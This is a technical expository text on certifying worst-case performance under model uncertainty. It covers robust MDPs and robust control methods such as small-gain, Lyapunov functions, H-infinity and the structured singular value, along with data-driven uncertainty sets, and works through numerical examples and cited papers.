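For larger models, the slope bound can come from an identity in Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*. It expresses the difference between a policy's returns in two environments as a sum over states, where each term multiplies the difference between the rows by the values of the next states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and don't depend on the next state, and that changing the parameter by ε moves at most ε of probability in any row. The next states' values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), and the discounted number of visits is also 1/(1 − γ), so the return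 changes by at most

ε · γ/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.9, this allows a slope of 90. Certifying the return to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 10, takes 270 tests for a parameter with a range of 0.6, and each test solves one set of linear equations. If the effects of several parameters add up, each one needs a finer grid, so two parameters take about 290,000 tests and three take about 530 million. A slope bound tailored to the model is often much smaller, but the number of tests in a full grid still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

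Another option is to divide the range into cells and run robust dynamic programming on the hull of each cell. The lowest of the resulting bounds certifies the whole family, without requiring a slope bound. For the robot, with six cells of width 0.1, the lowest bound is 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.14, which occurs in the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 and in the cell at the other end. Halving only these two cells raises the certificate to 0.15. Division can stop once every cell's bound is above the required level.

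The check v ≤ Tv also has a version for linked families, in which the claimed values depend on the parameter. It requires, for every state s and every p,

v(s; p) ≤ expected reward + γ · expected v(s′; p), both in environment p

For any single p, this is the ordinary check with one known kernel, so v(s; p) is at most the return in that environment. The minimum of v(s; p) over p is therefore a certificate against a fixed adversary. For the bridges, we can claim 1 − p at bridge B, which is exact, and 0.16 at bridge A. The check at A is 0.16 ≤ p(1 − p), as in the introduction.

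Both of these claims are linear functions of p. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used linear functions of the uncertain parameters to evaluate policies approximately and efficiently. Li and colleagues point out that this approximation is accurate only for small uncertainty sets. The true values are ratios of polynomials in the parameters, which a linear function can't match closely over a wide range, so dividing the range into cells helps here too. With several parameters, the check can be difficult because it requires showing that quadratic functions stay non-negative over the whole set. Solvers then use conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for this, which can lower the bound they certify.

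### What gradient methods guarantee

With many parameters, one can follow the slope of the return towards worse environments instead of covering the whole set, but this search can miss the worst case. Starting from p = 0.4, it moves down to p = 0.2 and finds the robot's worst case. If it starts at exactly p = 0.5, the slope is zero, so it stops in the best environment, where the return is 0.25.

Li and colleagues' first algorithm avoids such traps by adding random noise to every step (Langevin dynamics) and moving the parameters back into the set whenever they leave it. After enough steps, the expected return in the final environment is within ε of the worst case, however the parameters are linked. The required number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parameters and faster than 1/ε⁴ as ε shrinks. It also depends on constants that the theorem doesn't specify, so a user can't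 tell when to stop. Even after enough steps, a single run can miss by more than ε. The guarantee implies only that the run's error is within 10ε with probability at least 90%.

The second algorithm, a Frank–Wolfe method, is much faster. It approximates the return by a linear function around the current kernel, finds the member of the family that minimizes this function, and moves part of the way there. It stops after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², with an error of at most

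D · (2ε + N)

N measures how far the family is from rectangular. It is the largest amount by which the linear function's minimum over the hull can be below its minimum over the family, and it is zero for s-rectangular sets. D is the largest ratio between the policy's discounted visit frequencies for the same state under two kernels in the hull. The theorem also assumes that the policy can get from any state to any other under every kernel in the hull, which excludes irreversible events such as falling off a bridge.

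Subtracting this error from the return that the algorithm finds would give a valid lower bound, but never a better one than the hull's. The error bound compares the final kernel with the worst rows for each state separately, and the hull contains every combination of such rows, so the error bound also limits how far the hull's worst case can be below the return found. The resulting lower bound can be weak even leaving aside the theorem's assumption, as in the bridges example. At p = 0.5, the linear approximation falls by 0.30 over the hull and not at all over the family, so N is at least 0.30. Since D is at least 1, the lower bound is at most 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, while the hull gives 0.04.

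*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds a similar factor to its error analysis, based on the distance to the closest rectangular set.

For certification, gradient methods are most useful as a strong form of testing. If the lowest return they find is close to the hull's bound, there is little reason to divide the parameter range into cells.

Li and colleagues also present a method for finding the best policy in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴. Each iteration needs an accurate worst-case evaluation of the current policy, so the difficulty of evaluation remains. The proof also relies on gradient dominance, which rules out globally poor policies that no small change can improve. The two-environment model of Kitamura and colleagues contains such a policy, so gradient dominance can't hold for every compact family.

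### Long-run averages against a fixed adversary

For long-run average rewards, a policy whose regret grows slowly enough reaches the best possible guarantee however the parameters are linked, as the previous section explained. In the theorem by Wang and Si, this guarantee is

lowest g(P) over all P in the family

where g(P) is the highest average reward available to someone who knows the kernel P. For a list of k environments, computing the guarantee takes only k ordinary planning problems, whereas finding a nearly optimal stationary policy for discounted costs is NP-hard for such lists.

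Wang and Si show why mistakes must be reversible with an example that has two possible kernels. The first action leads permanently either to a state with reward 1 per step or to one with reward 0, and the kernel determines which action leads where. A policy chosen with knowledge of the kernel averages a reward of 1 per step. Any policy chosen without that knowledge averages at least ½ less per step under one of the two kernels, because the first action can't be undone. If every kernel is weakly communicating and the set of kernels is compact, a worst environment is also certain to exist.

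A certificate for a finite period also needs a proven bound on regret. If the regret over T steps is at most B(T) in every environment, the expected average over those steps is at least the lowest g(P) minus B(T)/T. For typical learning algorithms B(T) grows roughly like √T, so reducing the possible shortfall B(T)/T tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps. Many published bounds hold only with high probability and for a number of steps chosen in advance. Wang and Si turn them into bounds on expected regret at all times by restarting the algorithm in periods of doubling length and discarding the old data each time.

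Their policy with a bounded shortfall can test the candidate worst kernel very reliably with relatively little added delay. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm is ρ, the expected time to detect a wrong kernel grows only in proportion to log(1/ρ), so cutting that chance from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only about doubles the expected delay. The policy can therefore make false alarms increasingly rare over time and still react quickly when the candidate is wrong.

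A policy's guaranteed average reward can be hard to compute even when the policy is known to be optimal. The network of acquaintances has no decisions, so its only policy is optimal. Every kernel is weakly communicating, because the process keeps returning to the people whom p can select. Yet the lowest average reward is 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group who all know each other, so computing it is NP-hard.

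## How does robust control certify systems with continuous states?

The certificates so far assign a value to each state or belief on a finite list. A temperature or a speed can take infinitely many values, so a certificate for a system with such states has to be a formula. Robust control is the branch of engineering that looks for these formulas, mostly for linear systems, where the next state is a matrix times the current state, plus the effects of control and outside disturbances. Control engineers call the policy a controller, and the system together with its controller a feedback loop.

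### An optimal controller with almost no margin for error

By the 1970s, engineers could compute the best controller for a linear system with known matrices, Gaussian noise and a penalty on squared errors and squared control effort. This is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. If it sees the whole state exactly and has a single control input, the loop stays stable even when the actuator (the motor or heater that carries out the commands) is half as strong as the model assumes, or any number of times stronger. Most real controllers see only noisy measurements and have to estimate the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such safety margin is guaranteed in that case.

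Doyle's counterexample has two states, one control input and one measurement. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by its modelled strength. The loop is stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight on state errors in the cost, and σ is the intensity of the noise that drives the system. If both equal 1, an actuator 5.6% stronger than modelled destabilizes the loop, and if both equal 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough. Doyle remarks that engineers often raised these two numbers hoping to make a design less sensitive.

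*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example, in which the optimal controller tolerates an increase of only 0.07%. An agent that learned this controller in a simulator would have the same weakness.

### Gain and the small-gain theorem

Suppose a room is x degrees away from its target temperature, and every hour a controller asks the heater for a correction of x/2. The heater actually delivers between 40% and 160% of the request, and draughts change the temperature by d. An hour later, the deviation is

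next x = 0.5x + w + d

where w is the heater's error, which lies between −0.3x and 0.3x. The loop is stable if the deviation dies out once the draughts stop.

We can measure the size of a signal over time by the square root of the sum of its squares, written ‖x‖. The gain of a component is the largest possible ratio of its output's size to its input's size. The heater's error has a gain of at most 0.3. The known part of the loop has a gain of 2, since a push of 1 degree leaves deviations of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. Starting from x = 0, this gives

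‖x‖ ≤ 2·(‖w‖ + ‖d‖) ≤ 0.6·‖x‖ + 2·‖d‖

and therefore ‖x‖ ≤ 5·‖d‖. The argument works because 2 · 0.3 is less than 1. The small-gain theorem generalizes it: a loop of two stable components is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

The theorem uses only the size of the heater's error, so it also covers a heater whose error changes from hour to hour or arrives late. The bound of 5 is exact here, because if the heater always delivers 40% of what is requested and a steady draught adds 1 degree an hour, the deviation settles at 5 degrees. But if the heater never delivered less than the request, the true gain would be 2, and the theorem would still give 5 because it ignores the error's sign.

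### Storage functions

A certificate can also work one step at a time, as the test v ≤ Tv did for discrete states. Let the cost be x² every hour, with no draughts. Suppose a function V is never negative and satisfies

x² + V(next x) ≤ V(x)

for every x and every allowed heater. Adding this inequality over time shows that the total cost is at most V(x) at the start. An upper limit on cost is a lower limit on performance, so V is a worst-case certificate. Engineers call such a V a Lyapunov function, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, or a storage function when the inequality includes outside disturbances.

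For the heater, V(x) = x²/0.36 works. The next deviation is at most 0.8 times the current one, so V falls by at least 36%, which is enough to cover this hour's cost. A room that starts 3 degrees off therefore has a total cost of at most 25, which is the total a heater stuck at 40% would produce. Because there is no discount factor here, the condition v ≤ Tv could accept a false bound, but requiring that V is never negative rules this out.

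With several state variables, the usual choice is a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. The inequality then holds for every state if and only if one matrix has no negative eigenvalues. If the allowed system matrices are weighted averages of a few corner matrices, checking the corners is enough, because V(Ax) is a convex function of the matrix A. Using only quadratics keeps the check easy but can make the bound conservative.

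### The H-infinity game

Now let an adversary choose the draughts. With unlimited draughts it could make the room as hot as it liked, so the game charges it γ²d² for a draught of d. It collects x² every hour. For a fixed heater setting, the most it can collect, net of charges, satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(x) = max over d of [ x² − γ²d² + V(next x) ]

As before, an inequality is enough for a certificate. If V is never negative and the right-hand side is at most V(x) for every heater setting, adding up over time gives

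total of x² ≤ γ² · (total of d²) + V(x at the start)

so the gain from draughts to temperature is at most γ.

For γ = 5, the function V(x) = 5x² passes. With the heater at 40%, the next deviation is 0.8x + d, and the slack in the inequality is

5x² − x² + 25d² − 5(0.8x + d)² = 0.8·(x − 5d)²

which is never negative. At 160% the slack is 3.8x² − 2xd + 20d², which is never negative either, and convexity covers every setting in between. No smaller γ is possible. Against a heater at 40%, the adversary can choose d = x/5, which holds the temperature where it is. It then collects x² and pays γ²x²/25 every hour, a profit without limit if γ is below 5.

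In H-infinity control, the designer also chooses the controller with the lowest achievable γ, which puts a minimum over control actions in front of the adversary's maximum. LQG control instead minimizes the average cost under random noise. Designers can combine the two. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) does so for LIGO, whose detectors each rely on more than 300 controllers that themselves add noise to the measurements. The optimal solutions tended to lie at the edge of instability, so the paper adds an H-infinity bound for the loop that controls one rotation of the mirrors and obtains controllers with acceptable margins.

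### Stable at every setting, unstable when the setting changes

For a fixed matrix, the spectral radius (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) gives the long-run growth factor per step, and the system is stable if this is below 1. A stable system can still have a large short-run cost, as Couthures, Bianchin and Hendrickx (2026) show in *Worst-Case Finite-Horizon Analysis of Perturbed LQR via the Performance Estimation Problem*. In their example, the control loop moves the value of the second state variable into the first, and then the state goes to zero. Model error can raise the factor for this move from 1 to 1.5, which increases the worst-case cost over two steps from 2 to 3.25 even though both eigenvalues remain zero.

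If a parameter can vary over time, eigenvalues can miss instability altogether. Call the perturbed matrix from this example A₁, and let A₂ be its mirror image:

A₁ = [0 1.5; 0 0], A₂ = [0 0; 1.5 0], A(θ) = θA₁ + (1 − θ)A₂

Rows are separated by semicolons, and θ ranges from 0 to 1. The eigenvalues of A(θ) are ±1.5·√(θ(1 − θ)), so the spectral radius is at most 0.75 and the system is stable for every constant θ. If the cost is the sum of the squares of both state variables, the total cost from a starting state of length 1 is at most 3.25.

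An adversary who alternates between the two matrices gets a very different result:

| Step | Matrix applied | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1, 0) |
| 1 | A₂ | (0, 1.5) |
| 2 | A₁ | (2.25, 0) |
| 3 | A₂ | (0, 3.375) |
| 4 | A₁ | (5.06, 0) |

The state grows by a factor of 2.25 every two steps and is over 3,000 times its original size after 20 steps, so the worst-case cost is infinite. This family has no common Lyapunov function, because such a function would have to decrease under both matrices, which would drive the state to zero under any order of switching. Each constant θ, however, has its own Lyapunov function, for instance x₁² + 3x₂² at θ = 1 and 3x₁² + x₂² at θ = 0.

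A common Lyapunov function guarantees stability even when the environment changes arbitrarily fast, so its absence doesn't show that any fixed environment is unstable. *Dynamic State-Feedback Control for LPV Systems* (2025) describes the same hazard from fast changes in linear parameter-varying (LPV) systems, which are linear systems whose matrices depend on a changing parameter.

### Limiting how fast the parameter can change

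Between a constant θ and a freely switching one lies a θ that can move by at most δ per step. For the robot's drifting wind, the remedy was to store the parameter in the state, and the same idea works here with a Lyapunov function that depends on θ. Take δ = 0.3 and

V(x, θ) = (1.1 − θ)·x₁² + (0.1 + θ)·x₂²

One step turns x₁ into a new second variable, 1.5(1 − θ)x₁, and x₂ into a new first variable, 1.5θx₂. The new weight on the second variable is at most 0.4 + θ, and the new weight on the first is at most 1.4 − θ. V therefore falls at every step if

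2.25(1 − θ)²(0.4 + θ) < 1.1 − θ and 2.25θ²(1.4 − θ) < 0.1 + θ

for every θ from 0 to 1. The two conditions are mirror images. The second is tightest near θ = 0.73, where it reads 0.804 < 0.831, so both hold and the system is stable.

In this example we can also find the exact limit on δ. Two steps multiply x₁ by 2.25(1 − θ)θ′, where θ′ is the next value of θ. Since θ′ is at most θ + δ, the product is at most 2.25·((1 + δ)/2)², which is below 1 only if δ is below 1/3. The same holds for x₂. At δ = 1/3, an adversary who alternates between θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3 can keep the state from shrinking, and at any higher δ the adversary can make it grow. The certificate at 0.3 is close to the best possible, since no certificate can reach 1/3.

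### The structured singular value

Most machines have several uncertain parts, and the small-gain theorem can greatly understate how much uncertainty these machines can tolerate. Suppose a loop contains two uncertain elements, δ₁ and δ₂. A signal is multiplied by 4 on its way from δ₁ to δ₂ and by 0.04 on its way back, so one trip round the loop multiplies it by 0.16·δ₁δ₂. The loop loses stability when this product equals 1, which requires at least one element of size 2.5 or more.

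The matrix of known connections, M = [0 4; 0.04 0], has a gain of 4, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for uncertainty below 0.25. The limit is this low because the theorem covers every uncertain matrix of a given size, including one that feeds a signal straight back through the factor of 4, even though the machine has no such connection.

The structured singular value, μ, accounts for which connections exist. It equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest uncertainty of the allowed structure that makes the loop break down, so here it is 1/2.5 = 0.4. If μ is below 1, the loop withstands every uncertainty of that structure with size up to 1. Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst credit John Doyle and Michael Safonov with introducing μ independently, in *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014).

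Computing μ exactly is NP-hard. For real-valued parameters, a puzzle about a network of acquaintances shows why. The puzzle is to decide whether the people can be split into two groups so that at least K pairs of acquaintances are separated, which is a version of the NP-hard maximum cut problem. Give each person i a parameter δᵢ between −1 and 1, and build a loop that multiplies a signal by

(1/4K) · sum over acquainted pairs of (δᵢ − δⱼ)²

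This factor is zero when every δ is zero. Because it is convex, it reaches its maximum at a point where every δ is 1 or −1. Such a point amounts to a division into two groups, where each separated pair adds 1/K to the factor and every other pair adds nothing. The factor can therefore reach 1, the value at which the loop breaks down, exactly when some division separates at least K pairs. Deciding whether μ is at least 1 would therefore solve the puzzle.

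Upper bounds are much easier to compute. If we measure one of the signals in units ten times as large, the factors 4 and 0.04 both become 0.4. This can't affect stability, but it reduces the gain of M from 4 to 0.4, so the small-gain theorem gives the exact answer. In general, engineers solve a convex problem to find the scaling D that minimizes the gain of DMD⁻¹, among scalings that leave the form of the uncertainty unchanged. Ball and colleagues report that the best scaling always gives μ exactly if there are at most three uncertain elements, each of which appears once in the loop and can shift a signal's timing as well as its size. With more elements, the bound can be arbitrarily conservative.

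In a system with dynamics, M depends on the frequency of the signal, so each frequency has its own μ. *dkpy* (2025), which presents a Python package for robust control, states that practitioners check the upper bound on a grid of frequencies. This check does not prove that the bound holds at every frequency, because a narrow peak could lie between two grid points. If one scaling works for all frequencies, the bounded real lemma covers the whole range with a single matrix inequality for a storage function, so no grid is needed.

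Engineers use μ to check performance as well as stability. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) applies it to a drone that must tolerate actuator failures while changing between hovering and forward flight. μ exceeded 1 at one design point for roll control and two for yaw control, all at or near hover, so the guarantee doesn't cover those conditions.

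### When the scaled bound is exact

The upper bound may be too pessimistic when the uncertainty is fixed, but results from the 1990s show that it is exact when the uncertainty changes over time. Ball and colleagues trace the results for arbitrarily fast changes to work by Jeff Shamma in 1994 and by Alexandre Megretski, Sergei Treil and Fernando Paganini, and those for slow changes to work by Kameshwar Poolla and Ashok Tikku in 1995.

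| How the uncertain elements behave | Exact condition for robust stability |
|---|---|
| Fixed | μ below 1 at every frequency, with some margin |
| Change arbitrarily slowly | Scaled gain below 1, with a scaling that may depend on frequency |
| Change arbitrarily fast | Scaled gain below 1, with one scaling for all frequencies |

The first condition is NP-hard to check, while the other two lead to convex problems. Robust MDPs are similar, since the rectangular hull is easy to handle and is exact when the adversary can change the environment at every step.

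Time variation helps because it makes the set of achievable energy surpluses convex, apart from its boundary. For a given signal circulating in the loop, an element's surplus is the energy that arrives at it minus the energy that has to leave it. An element that can change over time and has a gain of at most 1 can turn any signal it receives into any later signal with no more energy, so the adversary succeeds if some signal leaves no element with a negative surplus. To see why the set is convex, take two signals, and send the first with 30% of the total energy and the second, much later, with the other 70%. They hardly overlap, so the surplus at each element is close to the weighted average of the original two. If the set stays clear of the region where no surplus is negative, a flat surface separates the set from that region, and the slopes of that surface give the scaling.

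Suppose μ is safely below 1 at every frequency, but even the best frequency-dependent scaling leaves a gain above 1. The loop then withstands every fixed uncertainty of size 1. But the result for slow changes implies that, however strictly we limit how fast the uncertainty can vary, some variation within that limit breaks the guarantee. Poolla and Tikku argued that the scaled bound is therefore more physically meaningful than μ, because real disturbances always vary a little.

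These theorems allow elements with memory of any length. A parameter that is a plain number, such as θ, has no memory, which is why a slow enough drift was harmless in the two-matrix example. Scalings still give valid bounds for such parameters, but the bounds may be conservative.

### Integral quadratic constraints

Scalings and small gain both describe an uncertain part by how much energy it can add. Integral quadratic constraints, or IQCs, which Megretski and Anders Rantzer introduced in 1997, allow many other descriptions. Let v be the signal that enters the uncertain part and w the signal that leaves it. As Wu (2026) defines the constraint in *State Feedback Control of State-Delayed LPV Systems using Dynamic IQCs*, a filter combines v and w into a signal z, and the inequality

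∫₀ᵀ z(t)ᵀ W z(t) dt ≥ 0

must hold for every end time T, where W is a fixed symmetric matrix. Engineers have collected constraints of this kind for delays, for actuators that reach their limits, and for other components that are hard to model exactly, including parts of neural-network controllers.

For the room heater, the constraint is simply that the total of 0.09x² − w² up to any hour is at least zero. To use it, we multiply it by a positive number and add it to the storage inequality. With V(x) = 5x² and the multiplier 50/3, the condition is

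5(0.5x + w + d)² − 5x² + x² + (50/3)·(0.09x² − w²) ≤ 25d²

for all x, w and d. After collecting terms, this becomes

5(0.5x + w + d)² ≤ 2.5x² + (50/3)w² + 25d²

which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because 0.25/2.5 + 3/50 + 1/25 = 1/5. Adding up over time, the constraint term is never negative, so we can drop it and get the same gain of 5. This proof no longer needs the heater's error to stay within 0.3x every hour. A late correction is acceptable as long as the running total of w² never exceeds 0.09 times that of x².

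The simplest constraints have no filter and treat each moment separately, so they can't distinguish a fixed parameter from a changing one. Couthures and colleagues show what is missing. Suppose an unknown matrix Δ of size at most ε turns the states x₀, x₁, … into the errors v₀, v₁, …. If Δ can change at every step, the only requirement is that each vₖ is at most ε times as long as xₖ. One fixed Δ can explain all the errors if and only if the table with entries

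ε²·(xᵢ · xⱼ) − vᵢ · vⱼ

has no negative eigenvalues. For example, errors of 0.3 and −0.3 in response to the states 1 and 1 are each within a limit of ε = 0.3, but no single number produces both. Their table has the eigenvalue −0.18.

This condition describes the worst case over a finite period exactly, but the resulting problem isn't convex. Dropping a constraint on the rank of a matrix makes it convex and gives an upper bound on the cost. A search over actual perturbations gives a lower bound. In one example system, the two bounds often differed, though the upper bound was tighter than the bound from constraints without a filter. The worst perturbation also depended on the length of the period. With another cost setting for the same system, it made the state spiral over periods of up to five steps and decay slowly along a line over longer ones.

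Wu combines IQCs with parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions in a system with two states, a parameter between −1 and 1, and a delay. The controller can measure both the parameter and the delay. For a delay of up to 2.5 time units that changes at a rate of at most 0.5, the guaranteed gain from disturbance to output was:

| Limit on the parameter's rate of change | Constant Lyapunov function | Parameter-dependent Lyapunov function |
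|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.65 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 3.65 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.53 |

Each figure is for a different controller, designed for that case, so the table compares the best guarantees a designer can get. Knowing that the parameter changes slowly lowers the guaranteed gain by about a third. For a shorter delay of up to 1 that could change faster, knowing the limit on its rate of change made almost no difference, and all the bounds were about 1.85.

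When the Lyapunov function depends on the parameter, checking the corners is no longer enough. Wu checked the inequalities at 11 parameter values, and *IQC-Based Output-Feedback Control of LPV Systems with Time-Varying Input Delays* (2026), which reports the same benefit from slow variation, used 41. As with any grid of tests, a full certificate would also need a bound on the slope between the tested values. The two-matrix example needed no grid because the cubic inequality covered every θ.

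### A satellite with 43 uncertain parameters

Linked parameters are also a problem in robust control because standard tools assume that each parameter varies independently within its own range, as Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis*. Their example is a satellite with a rigid body and two large flexible solar panels, which has 43 uncertain mechanical parameters and 50 state variables in the full loop. Only about 22% of the box formed by the parameter ranges describes a satellite that could exist, because in the rest the panel's vibrating parts would have more mass than the panel itself. A bound over the whole box would be valid but possibly conservative, like a bound over the rectangular hull.

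Kassarian and colleagues instead search for the worst case among the possible satellites. In one test of an early version of the controller, they drew 100 batches of 460 random satellites. A batch of that size gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of the possible satellites, by volume, are worse than the worst one drawn. They then started a local search from the worst satellite in each batch. These searches consistently found a case closer to instability, or further into it, than any of the 46,000 random samples. Each search took between 3 and 9 seconds.

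They used the same search to design a controller, adding each bad case to a list and redesigning until the search found no serious violation. All ten runs finished in 22 to 66 minutes, with 12 to 24 cases on the list. The final check drew 6,910 more satellites and searched again from the worst of them. Because the search is local, the final controller still has no worst-case certificate.

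## Where does the family of environments come from, and what does the guarantee then say?

In the examples so far, the uncertainty sets were given, such as a wind between 0.2 and 0.8 or a pump that stays sound with probability 0.7 to 0.9. In practice someone has to supply these ranges, and what a certificate means depends on how they do it.

### Physical limits, expert judgement and data

Some limits follow from physics or from how a machine works. A heater can't exceed its rated power, and a broken pump can't repair itself. If a set is built only from such limits, a certificate over it has no error rate, because it holds whenever the limits are correct. But these sets tend to be wide. Physics alone would allow the robot's p to be anything from 0 to 1, and the worst-case value would then be 0.

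Experts can narrow the set. An engineer who has worked at the site for years might be confident that p never drops below 0.2. That judgement does not come with a probability of being right. One can estimate this probability by checking how often the engineer's earlier ranges contained the true values once they were known, but no such record exists for a new kind of system.

Expert knowledge of a model's structure can be more useful than guesses at its numbers. Li and colleagues tested this with a model of machine repair that has ten states and two actions, so it has 200 transition probabilities. Knowing which transitions are impossible leaves 25 unknown parameters, and knowing which probabilities are equal leaves five. With five unknowns, the policies their method found after 500 observed steps had a discounted cost of 6.02 in the true environment, where the lowest possible cost is 5.98.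 With 25 unknowns, the cost was between 6.48 and 8.40, depending on the confidence level.

Data can narrow the set further and let an analyst calculate how often the method of building the set will fail. That calculation assumes the data come from the environment in which the policy will run.

### From the set to the return

Let D be the data, U(D) the set built from them, and P* the true environment. Suppose that U(D) contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ. For any policy π, let c(π, D) be its worst-case value over U(D). Whenever the set contains P*, the true return R(π, P*) is one of the values over which c(π, D) is the minimum, so the bound holds. It can fail only if the set misses P*. Therefore

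probability that c(π, D) ≤ R(π, P*) ≥ probability that U(D) contains P* ≥ 1 − δ

This probability comes from the randomness in the data. For δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance, before the data are collected, that they will produce a true bound. Afterwards the bound is either true or false, and 95% is the success rate of the method. In the Bayesian reading, the data are fixed and P* is random, with a distribution that combines a prior with the data. Petrik and Russell (2019) prove the result in both readings in *Beyond Confidence Regions*.

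If the set contains P*, the bounds for all policies hold at once. A designer can therefore use the same data to choose a policy and to certify it. Any set that contains this one includes P* at least as often, so the rectangular hull has at least the same confidence level.

### Intervals from counts

Suppose an action led to a certain state in 900 of 1,000 independent trials, so that the estimate p̂ is 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the true p. For n trials and any h,

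probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ h is at most 2·exp(−2nh²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the half-width of the interval:

h = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, h is 0.043, so the interval runs from 0.857 to 0.943.

The certificate requires the intervals for all of a model's many probabilities to be right at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of m intervals fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, so giving each interval a failure chance of δ/m keeps the total at most δ. With 1,000 probabilities, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2,000/δ), and the half-width grows from 0.043 to 0.073. With a million probabilities, it would be 0.094.

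The number of observations matters much more than the number of probabilities, which appears inside a logarithm. In the model with 1,000 probabilities, an action tried only ten times has a half-width of 0.73, so the data barely constrain its probabilities. One rarely visited state can therefore make the worst-case value poor.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. Methods designed for counts of successes give narrower intervals. For 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.92, which is less than half the width of the Hoeffding interval.

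Another way to shrink the sets is to treat every transition that never occurred in the data as impossible, as Petrik and Russell did for the Hoeffding sets in their experiments. The guarantee then no longer holds. If a transition that breaks the machine has probability 0.001, for example, it will be missing from 1,000 observations about 37% of the time.

### What separate intervals leave out

Separate intervals for each transition probability don't account for links between transitions. Suppose a robot must pass ten gates of identical design, and it passed each gate in 90 of 100 trials. Ten separate intervals that hold together with 95% confidence have a half-width of 0.173, which certifies a chance of at least 0.727¹⁰, or 0.04, of passing all ten. If the gates share the same probability, the analyst can pool the 1,000 trials. The half-width then falls to 0.043, and the certified chance rises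 to 0.857¹⁰, or 0.21. If the true probability is 0.9 per gate, the true chance of passing all ten is 0.35.

Pooling works only when the success probabilities are equal, and on the two bridges they are p and 1 − p. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trial crossings of each bridge in the same constant wind and succeeds 500 times on each. With 95% joint confidence, each success rate lies between 0.453 and 0.547. If the two rates are treated separately, the certified lower bound on their product is 0.453², or 0.205. If the calculation uses the fact that both bridges share one wind, the product is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.248 over that interval.

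Separate intervals also waste information when no parameter is shared. Their product includes the corner where every estimate is off in the harmful direction by as much as its interval allows, which is extremely unlikely if the errors are independent.

A set based on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each candidate kernel, excludes such corners. Li and colleagues describe a construction of this kind by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. Let ξ be the list of unknown parameters and ξ̂ the estimate that makes the data most likely. The set contains every ξ whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum. Near the maximum the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic, so the set is approximately an ellipsoid:

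(ξ − ξ̂)ᵀ H (ξ − ξ̂) ≤ c

The matrix H describes how sharply the log-likelihood falls in each direction, and c depends on the confidence level. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, no unbiased estimator can be more precise in large samples than the maximum-likelihood estimate. Li and colleagues conclude that the ellipsoid is the smallest possible confidence set in the limit of large samples. It isn't rectangular, because the single budget c covers the errors in all rows together. For small samples, its confidence level is only approximate.

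To see the difference, suppose that 25 parameters in different rows have independent, roughly normal errors, each with standard error σ, and that the return falls by 1 for every unit of error in each parameter.

| Set with 95% confidence | Largest fall in the return |
|---|---|
| 25 separate intervals | 77σ |
| Ellipsoid | 31σ |
| Rectangular hull of the ellipsoid | 153σ |

Taking the ellipsoid's hull so that dynamic programming applies gives a worse bound than the plain intervals do. The ellipsoid itself can also give a worse bound. If the return depends on just one of the 25 parameters, the ellipsoid's bound is 6.1σ and the interval's is 3.1σ. So the set with the smallest volume need not give the highest certificate for a particular policy.

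Li and colleagues report that, in the machine-repair problem, policies computed for the s-rectangular hull cost up to 30% more in the true environment than policies computed approximately for the original set. Policies computed for the sa-rectangular hull cost up to 60% more.

### Bayesian sets

Even the ellipsoid's 31σ is far from the best possible bound in this example. The sum of 25 independent errors has a standard error of 5σ and exceeds 8.2σ only 5% of the time. The ellipsoid's bound is weaker because it holds for every policy and every reward function at once, while a certificate needs to hold for only one policy and one reward function.

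Petrik and Russell built sets that use this freedom. They start from a Bayesian model and draw 1,000 samples from the posterior, the distribution of the unknown probabilities given the data. Their simpler method takes the smallest L1 ball around the average row that contains nearly all the samples. The second method, RSVF, fits the sets to the values of the successor states:

1. Start with a guess v at the value of each state.
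2. For each state and action, find the level that the next state's expected value under v exceeds with high posterior probability.
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains a row whose expected value is at or below that level.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls. If they are not also safe for the resulting values, add those values to the list and build balls that are safe for every entry.

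The balls don't have to contain the true probabilities for the bound to be valid. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials and a uniform prior on the success probability p, the posterior probability that p is above roughly 0.88 is 95%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a set containing only 0.88 almost certainly excludes the true p, but it still gives a valid bound with 95% probability, because the bound holds whenever p is at least 0.88.

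In a test with one action and five successor states, Petrik and Russell compared bounds meant to hold with 95% confidence against the true value over 200 simulated datasets. Bounds from Hoeffding sets and from the simpler Bayesian sets never exceeded the true value, so both were more conservative than necessary. RSVF's bounds were tighter and exceeded it 5% of the time, which matches the 95% target. In two complete MDPs, a standard benchmark and a population model from ecology, RSVF's bounds were again tighter but never exceeded the true value, so they were still somewhat too conservative.

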